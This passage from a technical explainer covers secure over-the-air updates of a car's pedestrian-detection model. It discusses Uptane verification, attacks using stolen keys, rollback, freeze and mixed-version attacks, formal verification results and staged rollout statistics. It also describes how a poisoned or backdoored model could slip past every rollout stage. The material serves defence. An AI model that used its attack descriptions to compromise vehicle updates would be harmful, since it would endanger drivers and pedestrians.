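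| Both Targets files together | They give the same name, size and hashes for e952, and the same hardware type and release counter | Use of a single stolen key or repository |
| The package | Its hash is the listed one; it suits the older camera computer; its release counter is 9, which is no lower than version 8's | Altered, unsuitable or outdated packages |

The gateway goes through the first four rows once for each repository. Under the standard, the car also limits how much data it accepts, because an attacker could otherwise fill its storage with an endless download. ECUs monitor download speed too, since an attacker can slow a transfer almost to a halt without breaking the connection.

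The gateway then sends the metadata and the package to the camera computer, which does its own checks in case an intruder controls the gateway. These may include every check in the table, which is known as full verification. The standard requires full verification for every Primary and recommends it for Secondaries.

Some ECUs are too slow or have too little memory for full verification. They may use partial verification, which checks only the time and the Director's Targets file before the ECU checks the package itself. An ECU that does this never compares the two repositories. It also doesn't read Root metadata, so it has no fully secure way to detect that the carmaker has withdrawn a key. The camera computer runs a neural network many times a second and can easily handle full verification, so the carmaker has no good reason to use partial verification there.

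### What an attacker gains from stolen keys

The table shows the most that an attacker could install on the camera computer with each set of keys, assuming the carmaker follows the standard's recommendations as well as its requirements.

| What the attacker controls | Full verification | Partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| The mobile connection, but no keys | Nothing, but can block updates | Nothing, but can block updates |
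| The Director's Targets key | Genuine packages only | Any software, with access to the car's internal network |
| The whole Director repository | Genuine packages only | Any software, with access to the car's internal network |
| The Image repository and its offline keys | Nothing the Director has not chosen | Nothing the Director has not chosen |
| Both repositories, but not the offline keys | Genuine packages only | Any software, with access to the car's internal network |
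| Both repositories and the offline keys | Any software, on every car | Any software, on every car |

An attacker who steals the Director's Targets key can sign an instruction to install a malicious package. The gateway rejects the instruction because the Image repository doesn't list that package. But if the camera computer uses partial verification, an attacker who is already inside the car's network can bypass the gateway and send the instruction directly. The camera computer accepts the instruction because the signature is genuine.

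Even when every ECU uses full verification, an attacker who controls the whole Director could leave all 400,000 cars on version 8 indefinitely or send them genuine packages that don't work together.

The last row is the worst case, and it falls outside Uptane's threat model, in which an attacker may control either repository but not both. That assumption is reliable only if the two are well separated. If one administrator account can reach both servers, and the offline keys are kept near that administrator's desk, one dishonest employee could take control of both repositories.

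Uptane also doesn't protect against a package that was compromised before it reached the Image repository. The standard treats malware inside a trusted package as out of scope, along with attacks on the systems that build software. For those problems, it refers readers to in-toto and to an add-on called Scudo. If somebody poisoned version 9's training data, every check in the first table would still succeed.

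### Downgrades, freezes and mixed versions

In a downgrade attack, which Uptane calls a rollback attack, the attacker makes a car install an older version with a known weakness. For example, if a researcher publishes a printed pattern that makes version 8 overlook pedestrians, and version 9 fixes the problem, an attacker would want the car to reinstall version 8. The signature on version 8 is still valid, so the car has to rely on the version numbers in the metadata and the package's release counter to reject it.

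The standard recommends both numbers but doesn't require the carmaker to include or increase them. Lorch and colleagues found that leaving out both lets an attacker replay old metadata and an old package without stealing any keys. They suggest a carmaker might leave them out if it considers two versions equivalent and wants to switch freely between them. If version 9 has a fault, the carmaker can instead release version 8 again with a higher counter.

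A freeze attack keeps the car on its current version. The attacker intercepts the car's requests and answers them with last month's metadata, which has valid signatures and lists version 8 as the newest. Expiry dates in the metadata are meant to expose this, but they work only if the car's clock is correct. If the clock is behind, the car accepts expired metadata, and if it is ahead, the car rejects good metadata and cannot update. Uptane advises against taking the time from GPS, because civilian signals are easy to fake, and recommends an authenticated internet time service.

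In a mixed-version attack, a car ends up with genuine packages that are incompatible with each other. The example cars are vulnerable because version 9 reports lower confidence scores than version 8, so the brake computer needs new thresholds. An attacker who lets version 9 through and blocks the brake update would make the car brake late. The single signature on e952 can't prevent this, since the thresholds are in another ECU's package. Lorch and colleagues found that an attacker inside the car's network can leave ECUs with incompatible versions without stolen keys. The carmaker can add its own check by having the brake computer read the camera computer's model version at each start and use the detections only if it has matching thresholds.

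### What formal verification found

Testers try a limited number of attacks on an update system. In formal verification, researchers describe the system and the attacker mathematically, and a program searches for any sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. If the search finishes without finding one, then no sequence of steps possible in that description breaks the rule.

Lorch and colleagues described a car with one Primary and two Secondaries that used minimal partial verification. They set eight rules, such as "ECUs never install software written by an attacker", and tested them in nine situations, ranging from no attacker to one who controlled every network link and held all the repositories' keys. They also wanted to know which of four optional protections mattered. Checking every combination would have taken 9 × 8 × 2⁴ = 1,152 runs, but their tool could work out the effect of the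 options within a single run. This left 72 runs, of which 69 produced an answer.

They found eleven weaknesses and count six of them as new. Three of the six are known attacks that need fewer stolen keys than earlier analysts had thought. The most serious of these lets an attacker run any software on a Secondary. An earlier analysis assumed that this attack required the Image repository's offline keys, but if the ECU uses partial verification, the attacker needs only the Director's online keys and access to the car's network.

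An attacker can carry out the new freeze attack without any keys by blocking the messages that give an ECU the time. The ECU's clock stops advancing, so old metadata never appears to expire. The standard did not require the ECU to abandon the update when the time was missing. One paragraph of Uptane's guide said to continue and another said to stop, and version 2.1.0 still contains both instructions. The gap would probably affect full verification too, because it relies on the same clock. A carmaker can close the gap by having the camera computer refuse updates and report a fault if it hasn't received an authenticated time for, say, two weeks.

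Two other attacks use the car's reports. In the first, the attacker holds back the car's signed manifest and delivers it weeks later. The Director has not received its one-time number before, so it accepts the manifest as current and may choose the wrong updates. In the second, the attacker does the same with a single ECU's report. Lorch and colleagues say that version 2.1 fixed both, and the current standard instructs the Director to check the time in each ECU's report, an instruction missing from version 1.2.

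In version 1.2, the same passage also required the Director to check the signatures on a manifest, but version 2.1 only recommends it. Lorch and colleagues showed that without this check, an attacker on the mobile connection can invent a manifest. The example carmaker should treat the recommendation as a requirement.

The Uptane standards body confirmed the findings, but they concern the written standard. Lorch and colleagues could find no complete, free implementation on which to try the attacks. A particular carmaker's system could have extra protections or extra faults, and tests by Kirk and colleagues point to extra faults. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that they turned a formal description of Uptane into tests and ran them on real hardware. Uptane's defences worked, but attacks such as freezing became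 possible when the software left out checks such as expiry dates.

Hagen and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, verified a different design, UniSUF. For each update, UniSUF creates a package of keys and instructions that only one vehicle can use. The software is in a separate repository. The supplier signs the software, and the carmaker then encrypts it and signs it again. The researchers used the program ProVerif to check that secrets stay secret, that nobody alters the software, that steps happen in the right order and that material from one update cannot be reused in another. All the checks succeeded, taking about two seconds of computing. The researchers also proved two further requirements by hand, including that every update eventually ends.

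UniSUF is meant for cars with many ECUs, but the model behind this result had one ECU per car, one supplier and one repository, so it could not reveal a mixed-version attack. Every connection in the model was also secure except in the step that sends software to the ECU. None of the requirements covers what happens after an attacker steals a key, which is the situation Uptane was designed for. Lorch and colleagues also gave their attacker far more power, so the two studies don't show that UniSUF is safer than Uptane.

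### How the car's reports grow

A manifest contains a signed statement from every ECU, so it grows with the number of ECUs. *zk-ScalHard* (Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues, July 2026) argues that this will become a serious problem as cars with 100 or more ECUs check for updates more often. In its measurements, the manifest for a car with 100 ECUs was 98.6 kilobytes, and the server took 15.47 seconds to verify it.

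Their alternative uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Controllers in different parts of the car each produce a proof that their local ECUs are genuine and unaltered. A central computer combines four of these into one proof for the whole car. That proof is 809 bytes and takes 2.1 seconds to verify, regardless of how many ECUs the car has.

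The saving in data matters little for the example fleet. If each of the 400,000 cars had 100 ECUs, one round of manifests would total about 39 gigabytes, while sending version 9 takes 400 terabytes, roughly 10,000 times as much. Uptane also allows a car to send only what has changed since its last report.

The checking time looks more worrying, but it probably reflects the software tested or the test set-up more than Uptane's design. At 15.47 seconds per car, one processor would need about 72 days to verify a single round of manifests, compared with 10 days for the new proofs. But 15.47 seconds is very slow for about 100 signatures, since an ordinary server processor can check thousands of common signatures a second. Tangade and colleagues measured Uptane's reference implementation, which Lorch and colleagues describe as based on an obsolete version of the standard.

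The Director uses the list of installed software to choose packages that work together, so a carmaker that replaced the list with a proof would need another way to find out what each car is running. Privacy is a stronger argument for the design, because a manifest describes a car's configuration in detail. The growth of manifests is no reason for the example carmaker to delay adopting Uptane.

### Secure boot and the car's own keys

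All these checks depend on the software that performs them. An attacker who could replace the camera computer's update program could remove the signature check. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. When the computer starts, it first runs a small program stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. That program checks the signature on the next program before running it, and each later program does the same for the one after it. If any check fails, the computer stops or starts an approved backup.

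Many cars also have an HSM inside their main ECUs. It can hold the private key an ECU uses to sign its reports, and it can store the release counter where ordinary software cannot lower it. The key for checking updates is public, so the HSM only has to stop anyone from replacing it.

A car's HSM is more exposed than the one in the carmaker's safe, because an attacker can buy a car and take it apart. Tangade and colleagues assume an attacker with brief physical access, for example at a service station. Such an attacker might disturb the chip's power supply while it checks a signature, making it skip the check, or work out a key from tiny variations in the chip's power use. Breier and Hou's scores for one such attack varied widely, which shows that the risk is hard to rate.

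The damage from a successful attack depends mostly on how the carmaker distributed its keys. If each ECU has its own key, an attacker who extracts one can impersonate that ECU in reports to the Director. They still can't sign an update, because the release key was never in the car. If all 400,000 cars share a secret key, an attacker who extracts it from one camera computer can use it against the whole fleet.

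Uptane requires each ECU to have unique identity keys to prevent replay attacks, but allows ECUs to share the keys that decrypt packages. It also permits symmetric keys, where the car and the server hold the same secret. These are faster, but a server break-in could force the carmaker to replace the keys in every vehicle. The camera computer is fast enough to use a private key that never leaves it.

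### Two storage slots and a parked car

The camera computer must never be left with only part of version 9 installed. Apertis' *System updates and rollback*, design notes for an operating system, lists what an update process should survive, including power loss, low voltage, a lost connection and full storage. The usual solution is two storage slots, as in the procedure Bhattacharjee and Shi describe.

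Suppose slot A contains version 8. The car writes version 9 to slot B while version 8 continues to run. It then reads slot B back and checks the hash again, because a storage fault could have changed the file as the car wrote it. If the hash matches, the car changes a marker that determines which slot the computer uses at the next start. If the battery fails before the marker changes, the car still starts version 8. If version 9 fails to start properly, the computer returns to slot A.

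That safety feature also gives an attacker a way to downgrade the car. Someone who can make version 9 fail its first few starts, perhaps by repeatedly cutting the power, gets version 8 back with all its known weaknesses. The carmaker can prevent this by raising the minimum release counter that the computer accepts at startup, but the car then loses version 8 as a fallback. Waiting until version 9 has run normally for a while makes sense, though the carmaker may have to raise the minimum sooner if version 9 closes a weakness that attackers are already using.

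Some small ECUs have room for only one copy of their software. Uptane allows these ECUs to overwrite it directly, and suggests first storing a backup elsewhere, such as on the Primary. The ECU can't do its job until the new software is complete. If an ECU has two slots, the car can do the slow copying during a journey and needs to be parked only for the switch, which might take a minute.

Uptane leaves the conditions for installation to the carmaker and gives a parked vehicle as an example. UniSUF goes further and takes the car offline during the most critical part of the update. The example car should check several signals, such as gear position, wheel speeds and the parking brake, to confirm that it is parked, since an attacker on the internal network could fake one of them. The camera and brake computers should also switch versions during the same stop. If either fails, both should return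 to their previous versions.

### Checking the weights every time they load

A car might install version 9 once and then load it several thousand times over the following years. The check at installation doesn't detect later changes to the file. An intruder who gains control of the camera computer could edit the weights in storage, and a failing memory chip could corrupt them. Galil and colleagues found that changing one or two well-chosen weights can ruin a detector.

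Secure boot may not catch this, because it checks programs, and engineers may store the weights as an ordinary data file so that they can update them separately. A November 2026 study of Apple's on-device models found a similar gap, with model files that could receive updates without a signature check. The study concerns phones and computers, so it doesn't show that any carmaker has made the same mistake, but it suggests that a company with strong protection for its programs can still overlook its models.

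The camera computer should hash the weights each time it loads them and compare the result with the hash in the signed manifest. It should load the weights into memory first and hash that copy, because an attacker might otherwise change the file after it is checked but before it is loaded.

The main objection to this check is the delay. At the speed measured on a conventional processor in the *Sentry* tests, hashing takes about three seconds per gigabyte. If the weights filled the whole package, a driver who started the car and pulled away at once would have no pedestrian detection for those three seconds. But a pedestrian detector is much smaller than that, and checking 50 megabytes of weights would take about 0.15 seconds. For larger models, the computer can hash the file in blocks as it loads them, or run the check when the driver unlocks the door.

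If the hash is wrong, the computer should load its backup copy. If that fails too, it should turn off automatic braking for pedestrians and warn the driver. It should also report the failure, which it can do in the Uptane manifest's field for detected attacks. A wrong hash in a single car is probably caused by a failing memory chip, but if fifty cars have the same wrong hash, an intruder is almost certainly responsible.

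Checks at loading can't detect later changes to the weights in memory. The computer can hash the weights again every few minutes, or occasionally run a stored test image with a known result. The test image would expose serious damage, but not a backdoor.

### The objection from owners and independent repairers

If a car accepts only software signed by its maker, its owner cannot install any other software. Critics argue that carmakers can use security as an excuse to control repairs, force customers to use their dealers and decide when a car becomes obsolete.

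Uptane's procedure could deny updates to a properly repaired car even if nobody intends it. The Director compares each manifest with its database and is supposed to reject a request if an ECU is missing. Suppose an independent garage replaces a broken camera computer with an identical one from a scrapped car. The old serial number disappears from the manifest, and the Director stops sending updates. Uptane's guide suggests that administrators might send the owner of a car with an unusual manifest to the nearest dealer. The owner would then have to pay the dealer or go without version 9.

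Carmakers can reply that a faulty pedestrian detector endangers people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a phone owner who installs unofficial software mostly risks their own data. The signature check also can't distinguish an enthusiast's careful modification from an attacker's backdoor. If an owner could switch the check off from the driver's seat, a thief or a malicious program might be able to switch it off too.

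This is a good argument for requiring signatures on models that steer or brake, but a poor one for rejecting the garage's replacement part, which runs the carmaker's own signed software. The carmaker could keep the signature check and let any qualified garage register a replacement part after the part proves with its own key that it is genuine. Hagen and colleagues cite Wang (2024) on protocols that do this. The protocols let a car confirm that the manufacturer approved its components, and they allow old components to be replaced with new ones.

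Delivery doesn't have to go through dealers either. Uptane's standard gives the example of a recall in which the carmaker mails USB sticks to owners as well as dealers. The signature protects the update however it arrives, so an independent garage could install e952 as safely as a dealer.

The objection is harder to answer for old cars. If the carmaker goes bankrupt or ends support after ten years, nobody else can sign a fix, so the signature check blocks repairs as well as malicious updates. The carmaker could leave its keys and build records with an independent body that would take over in that event. Someone could steal the keys from that body too, so it would need the same protection as the carmaker's own signing system.

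## Releasing the update to a few vehicles first

A car that has passed all those checks is running exactly the model the carmaker approved, including any faults the carmaker overlooked. The carmaker can limit the damage from such faults with a staged rollout, in which a small group of cars gets the update first and larger groups follow if nothing goes wrong.

### A data file that went to everyone at once

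On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running its software. The file affected 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New program code, which included the company's AI models, went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike updated its files of detection rules more often and released them without these stages.

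The fault had been in the software for months. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Until July, every rule of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The company's tests used the same setting, so neither they nor the four earlier rules exposed the fault. One of the July rules required a specific value in the 21st field, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing value. An automatic checker had approved the file containing this rule because the checker was written as if the program supplied 21 values.

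Like version 9's weights, the faulty file was data that changed how an existing program behaved, although it was not an AI model. A carmaker that stages its program updates but sends out weights as ordinary data could make the same mistake. The crashes began soon after the file arrived, so a first group of 1,000 computers would almost certainly have exposed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) explains that Microsoft requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results.

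### The stages for version 9

The table shows a plan that the example carmaker could follow. The group sizes, times and stopping rules are illustrative.

| Stage | Cars and time | What the carmaker measures | Who decides | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | No customer cars, a few days | Pedestrians that version 8 detects and version 9 misses; false detections; processing time | Test team | An unexplained new miss within braking distance |
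| Shadow mode | 10,000 cars, 14 days | Disagreements between the versions; braking that version 9 would have requested | Test and safety teams | Several similar misses, or frequent false braking requests |
| Company cars | 500 cars, 7 days | Failed installations, restarts, drivers' reports | Head of vehicle safety | One unexplained emergency stop |
| Small random group | 10,000 cars, 30 days | Rates of braking and other events, compared with cars on version 8 | Release board | A statistical alarm, or one serious event that engineers trace to version 9 |
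| Larger group | 100,000 cars in total, 7 days | The same rates for each computer, climate and region | Release board | The same, even if only one kind of car has the problem |
| Whole fleet | 400,000 cars | The same rates, and cars that have missed the update | Release board | The same |

Regression tests check whether the new version fails at anything the old one could do. Suppose version 8 misses 1,000 of the pedestrians in the recorded clips and version 9 misses 700. Version 9 might have fixed 500 of the old misses and added 200 new ones, so the team has to review those 200 before relying on the better total. The team also needs to reserve some clips for the final decision, because a model that engineers retrain repeatedly until it passes the same test may do well only on the clips in that test.

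Unlike a recording, a simulation can show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier, because the simulated traffic responds to the car. Engineers can also change one detail at a time, such as the rain or the colour of a coat, and measure when braking begins. But a detector may respond differently to computer-generated images than to real ones.

In shadow mode, version 9 processes live camera images while version 8 still controls the brakes. At 50 pedestrians per car per day, 10,000 cars would give version 9 7 million encounters in two weeks. A fault that occurs once in a million encounters would occur about seven times. If the versions disagreed in one encounter in 1,000, the cars would produce 7,000 clips. Reviewers should start with the ones where the pedestrian was in the car's path.

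The drivers' behaviour helps reviewers find errors. If version 9 would have braked hard but the driver carried on safely, the detection was probably false. If the driver braked hard for a person whom neither version detected, the braking reveals a miss that comparing the versions would not. Shadow mode can't show how following traffic would react to version 9's braking, and it needs a computer with enough spare capacity to run both models.

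Company cars are the first vehicles in which version 9 can affect the brakes. Employees tend to recognize unusual behavior and know whom to tell, but many of them live near the same office and drive in the same weather. This stage is therefore useful for finding obvious faults but not for estimating how often a rare one will occur.

A computer should randomly pick the small group of cars that gets the update and a second group that stays on version 8 for comparison. Without random selection, the carmaker can't easily tell whether a difference comes from the model or the drivers. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, illustrates the problem. It reports 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking events with Tesla's supervised driving system than with manual driving in cars that have active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does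 not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that drivers choose when to use the system.

Counts of braking events are also ambiguous because version 9 itself triggers the brakes, so fewer events could mean smoother driving or more missed pedestrians. A car keeps no record of a person it failed to detect. To find possible misses, the carmaker can keep version 8 running in the background in the first groups of vehicles and upload any clip where version 8 detects someone and version 9 does not.

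### What carmakers and robotaxi operators do

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company approves a release. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that safety-relevant software updates get the same kind of analysis as the original service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's twelve criteria for approving a release. These include cybersecurity, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and predicted collision rates, which Waymo compares with human driving and with its earlier releases.

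At Waymo, each method of assessment has an owner, who reports the results. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board also approves how the release will happen, and can spread the rollout over time, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage between cities according to how well Waymo understands conditions there. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them when a release is late. It does not publish the targets in this paper, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are.

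For privately owned cars, much of the public information comes from owners. Roamer's *When will I get the Rivian software update?* uses data from an independent service that tracks the cars of Rivian owners who link their accounts. It reports that Rivian releases an update to a small group first and then in waves. Most rollouts in 2026 reached 95% of the eligible tracked vehicles within three weeks, with a median of nine days.

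The first group isn't always small, at least among tracked cars. Roamer's *Rivian Software Update 2026.07* (2026) counted 4,767 vehicles that Rivian selected for an April release. Rivian selected 1,942 of them on the first day and 1,114 on the second, or 64% in two days. If the rest of the fleet followed the same pattern, a fault that took three days to appear would have reached most of Rivian's vehicles. But owners who track their updates aren't typical, and the share of all Rivian vehicles selected in those two days may have been much lower. All but 15 of the 1,942 vehicles belonged to subscribers to a paid connectivity service, who get priority. Subscribers may drive more than other owners or live in different places.

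Rivian began a September release for the R2 more cautiously. It selected 56 tracked cars on a Friday, five over the holiday weekend and 276 over the next two days, according to Roamer's *Rivian Software Update 2026.31.40* (2026). *How Rivian Software Updates Roll Out to Your Vehicle* (Castillo, 2026) describes weekend pauses like this one as usual. Releasing to small groups has limited harm before. 404 Media's *Rivian Pushes Software Update That Breaks Infotainment System* reported that a faulty Rivian update in 2023 reached about 3% of customers.

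Tesla's "Wave 1" employees receive updates several weeks before the public, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Is Now Watermarking Software Update Release Notes For Employees*. Basenor (2026), a car accessory seller citing owners' trackers, reported that the first batch of an August release reached less than 1% of the fleet. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with Tesla's earlier practice. When Tesla first widened access to its driving software, it accepted only drivers with a perfect safety score of 100 and then added those with 99, InsideEVs reported. Starting with careful drivers is a sensible way to limit harm, but they are a poor sample for predicting how the software will perform with other drivers, because they may correct its mistakes sooner.

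### Covering every computer, climate and region

The older and newer camera computers in the example fleet run different conversions of version 9, so each could have its own faults. Software can differ even more between a carmaker's computer models. Tesla's V12.6 driving software for its older HW3 computer was a separate branch from the V13 software for newer cars, according to Not Tesla App's *How Tesla releases software updates and when you will get an update*. A successful V13 release would have been weak evidence that V12.6 would work. Microsoft's David Weston similarly said that releasing security updates in stages guards against "false assumptions" about location and hardware, the trade publication CRN reported.

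Climate affects camera images and the vehicle's computer. Low sun, snow on the lens and pedestrians' heavy coats change what the camera records, and a hot computer may slow down to prevent damage. Regions also differ in street lighting, clothing, road layout and which side of the road people drive on.

Random selection alone can leave small groups almost untested. If 2,000 of the 400,000 cars are in Norway, a random group of 10,000 will include about 50 of them. The carmaker should set a minimum number of cars for each important group and select them at random within that group. Because Norwegian cars will then be overrepresented, the carmaker has to weight the results when estimating the rate for the whole fleet.

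The carmaker can't test 3,000 cars in every combination of computer, climate and region. Two computers, four climates and five regions make 40 combinations, which would require 120,000 cars. The carmaker can use recorded clips and simulation for the rare combinations and check them again during the larger stages. Seasons are harder to cover, because a group that tests version 9 in July won't encounter snow unless some of its cars are in the southern hemisphere. If the release can't wait, the carmaker should watch the cars in cold regions closely when winter comes, even if the rollout ended months earlier.

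### How many cars and how many hours

Some faults affect only certain cars. Suppose version 9 fails in 1 car in 1,000 because of a slight difference in the camera lens. A randomly chosen car has a 0.999 chance of being unaffected, so the chance that a group contains at least one affected car is:

1,000 cars: 1 − 0.999^1,000 = 0.63

3,000 cars: 1 − 0.999^3,000 = 0.95

If a fault affects one car in 1,000, releasing the update to 1,000 cars first gives a 63% chance of revealing it, and releasing it to about 3,000 raises the chance to 95%. These figures assume that the fault appears while the carmaker is monitoring the cars. The fault would affect about three cars in the group of 3,000, compared with about 400 if the update went to the whole fleet.

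If the fault occurs only with the newer computer, a random group of 3,000 cars from the whole fleet is too small. Only 150,000 of the 400,000 cars have that computer, so the group would include about 1,125 of them, and the chance of finding the fault would fall to 68%. To restore the chance to 95%, the carmaker would need about 8,000 cars chosen at random, or 3,000 chosen from those with the newer computer. Engineers might also dismiss a single case as a broken camera. If they need to see two cases before they suspect the update, a 95% chance requires about 4,700 cars with the newer computer.

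Other faults can occur in any car at any time, so the total number of hours matters more than the number of cars. If events occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of no events in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without an event, the carmaker can therefore rule out rates above about 3/T with 95% confidence.

To rule out more than one event per 100,000 hours, the carmaker needs 300,000 hours without an event. A group of 10,000 cars driving an hour a day would take 30 days. Even then, a serious problem could remain. The whole fleet drives 400,000 hours a day, so it could still have an average of up to four events a day.

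Testing for rarer harms takes far more driving. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies the same formula to a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles. With a safety factor of two, vehicles would have to drive about 844 million miles without a failure.

Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision due to the driving system's performance. The formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 3.8 such collisions per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates that Waymo's robotaxis had 4.8 to 6.3 reported crashes per million miles in four US cities. Waymo's figure includes crashes regardless of who caused them, and Tesla's cars had a human supervisor, so the figures can't be used to rank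 the two systems. But they show that 793,000 miles is a short distance for measuring crashes. At Waymo's rate, the 500 company cars would probably have no crash in a week if each drove 30 miles a day.

If one event occurs during the test, the 95% limit rises from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the example carmaker would need 474,000 hours, or 47 days instead of 30, to rule out the same rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers a safety monitor that fails after a long run without failures. Under the most pessimistic of its theorems, no finite amount of further failure-free use restores the assessor's earlier confidence. The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions, so the carmaker should find out why the event happened rather than simply extend the test. If a fault in version 9 caused it, the corrected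 model is a new version and the count starts again.

All of these calculations assume that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that both assumptions can fail when the software or the environment changes. For example, data from thirty dry days in June provide little evidence about the rate on wet November evenings.

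### Looking at the results every day

The carmaker shouldn't wait 30 days before looking at the data, because the first cars to get the update could be hurting people in the meantime. But an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the team runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. If the team repeats the test on 20 days as the data builds up, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 25%. A team that is keen to finish might make the opposite and more dangerous mistake of checking every day and expanding the release the first time the numbers look good.

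Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. Suppose the carmaker compares 10,000 cars on version 9 with 10,000 on version 8 and counts hard braking with no obvious cause. It wants to know whether version 9 has doubled the rate. The test works as follows:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each event in the version 9 group multiplies the score by 4/3, because such an event is 4/3 times as likely under a doubled rate as under equal rates.
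3. Each event in the version 8 group multiplies it by 2/3, for the corresponding reason.
4. The release stops if the score reaches 20.

If the versions are equally good, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. After 30 events, 21 of them on version 9, the score is about 11 and the release continues. With 22 on version 9, the score is about 22 and the release stops. An ordinary test planned for exactly 30 events would stop the release at 20 events on version 9, so a test that allows checking at any time is somewhat less sensitive. If version 9 doubles the rate, the score will take about 55 events on average to reach the limit.

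This simple test looks for a doubling, so a smaller change, such as a 40% increase, might never push the score to 20. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops sequential tests for event counts that also give a range for the difference between versions, updated as data arrives. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) extends the approach to whole distributions. A carmaker could use that to detect that version 9's slowest detections have become slower even though the average hasn't changed.

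These methods come from companies that update apps and websites. Netflix uses sequential tests when it releases software, according to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022). The paper describes releasing a new version to a tiny random group of users and reverting if errors increase. Adjusting for known differences between devices shortened the test. A carmaker could likewise adjust for how often each car braked hard before the update.

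A carmaker may wait weeks for 55 unexplained braking events, whereas a streaming company gets plenty of errors within minutes. The carmaker will also watch many measurements at once. If it watches 50, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect two or three false alarms in every good release. Raising the limit for each measurement from 20 to 1,000 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%, but real faults then take longer to detect.

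A carmaker shouldn't wait for statistics before responding to a single grave event. If version 9 fails to detect a pedestrian whom version 8 detects, and the car hits that person, the carmaker should stop the release the same day. Favarò and colleagues note that single events have blocked entire Waymo deployments and restricted active ones.

### Why a backdoor can pass every stage

CrowdStrike's fault survived months of normal use because no file had used the 21st value. A backdoor in version 9 could stay hidden in the same way if the attacker kept its trigger, such as a printed poster, off the streets until the whole fleet had the update. The 10,000 cars in the random group would then record 300,000 hours without an event. The 3/T limit would be correct only for the conditions those cars had met, which would not include a crossing with the poster beside it.

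Larger groups of vehicles don't help if the trigger is absent from all of them. Keeping the schedule secret also offers little protection, because services like Roamer publish a rollout's daily progress. An attacker could use that information to choose when to attack.

Staging helps when the attacker has less control over when the trigger appears. Cars in the early groups may encounter a trigger based on an everyday object, such as an umbrella, by chance. If one pedestrian encounter in 100,000 includes the trigger, 10,000 cars will meet it about five times a day. The carmaker still has to notice that the update missed the pedestrian, which is another reason to keep version 8 running in the background.

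The carmaker can continue that comparison in a few thousand randomly chosen cars after the rollout ends. If the attacker then puts up the posters, some of those cars may upload clips in which version 8 detects a person and version 9 doesn't. The comparison won't work if version 8 was trained on the same poisoned data, and the first clip may arrive after someone has been hurt.

### When the update fixes a known danger

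Each day the rollout is staged, most of the fleet stays on version 8, which has a known weakness at night. Bhattacharjee and Shi argue that long delays are a safety risk, and prefer small, frequent updates to large, rare ones. They cite Waymo, which began deploying a fix within days of an incident with a towed truck.

The argument for small updates is weaker for AI models than for ordinary code, because retraining a model to fix one behaviour can also change others. Version 9 therefore needs broad testing even if its purpose is narrow.

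The carmaker can still estimate the harm from the delay. Suppose version 8's weakness causes one collision every ten days across the fleet, and version 9 would prevent all of them. Under the plan in the table, the first 10,000 customer cars get version 9 on day 21, the next 90,000 on day 51 and the remaining 300,000 on day 58. That adds up to about 22 million car-days of waiting, or five or six collisions that an immediate release would have prevented.

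Skipping the stages would be worthwhile only if a hidden fault were unlikely or fairly harmless. If version 9 has a 5% chance of having a serious fault that staging would catch, that fault would have to cause about 110 collisions in an immediate release for the two options to be equally safe. Few faults would cause that many before the carmaker noticed, so on these numbers the full plan is too slow.

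A shorter plan works much better. The carmaker could run shadow mode and the company cars at the same time for three days, send version 9 to 50,000 random cars for six days, and then release it to everyone. The larger group would still collect 300,000 hours of driving. The delay would lead to about one extra collision, and the break-even point would fall to about 17.

The shorter plan has its own risks. A fault that affects 1 car in 1,000 would reach 50 cars in the first customer group instead of 10. Six days may pass without heavy rain, and that is too little time to reveal a fault that develops slowly, such as a program that gradually fills the computer's memory. These risks are reasonable when cars are already hitting people, but not for a routine update that makes lane markings look smoother on the display.

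The release calendar can matter more than the rollout stages. Ford has moved to quarterly updates in the United States and three a year in Europe, according to Jalopnik's *Automakers Are Changing How They Roll Out Over-The-Air Updates* (2026). A fix that just missed a quarterly release could wait three months before staging began, so a carmaker with such a calendar needs a separate route for urgent fixes.

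Once the update has worked well in the random group, the carmaker could give priority to cars that often drive in cities after dark, where version 8's weakness does the most harm. Prioritizing these cars earlier would bias the comparison, because they meet more pedestrians than the rest of the fleet and would report more events with either version.

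## Stopping a bad update and recovering the fleet

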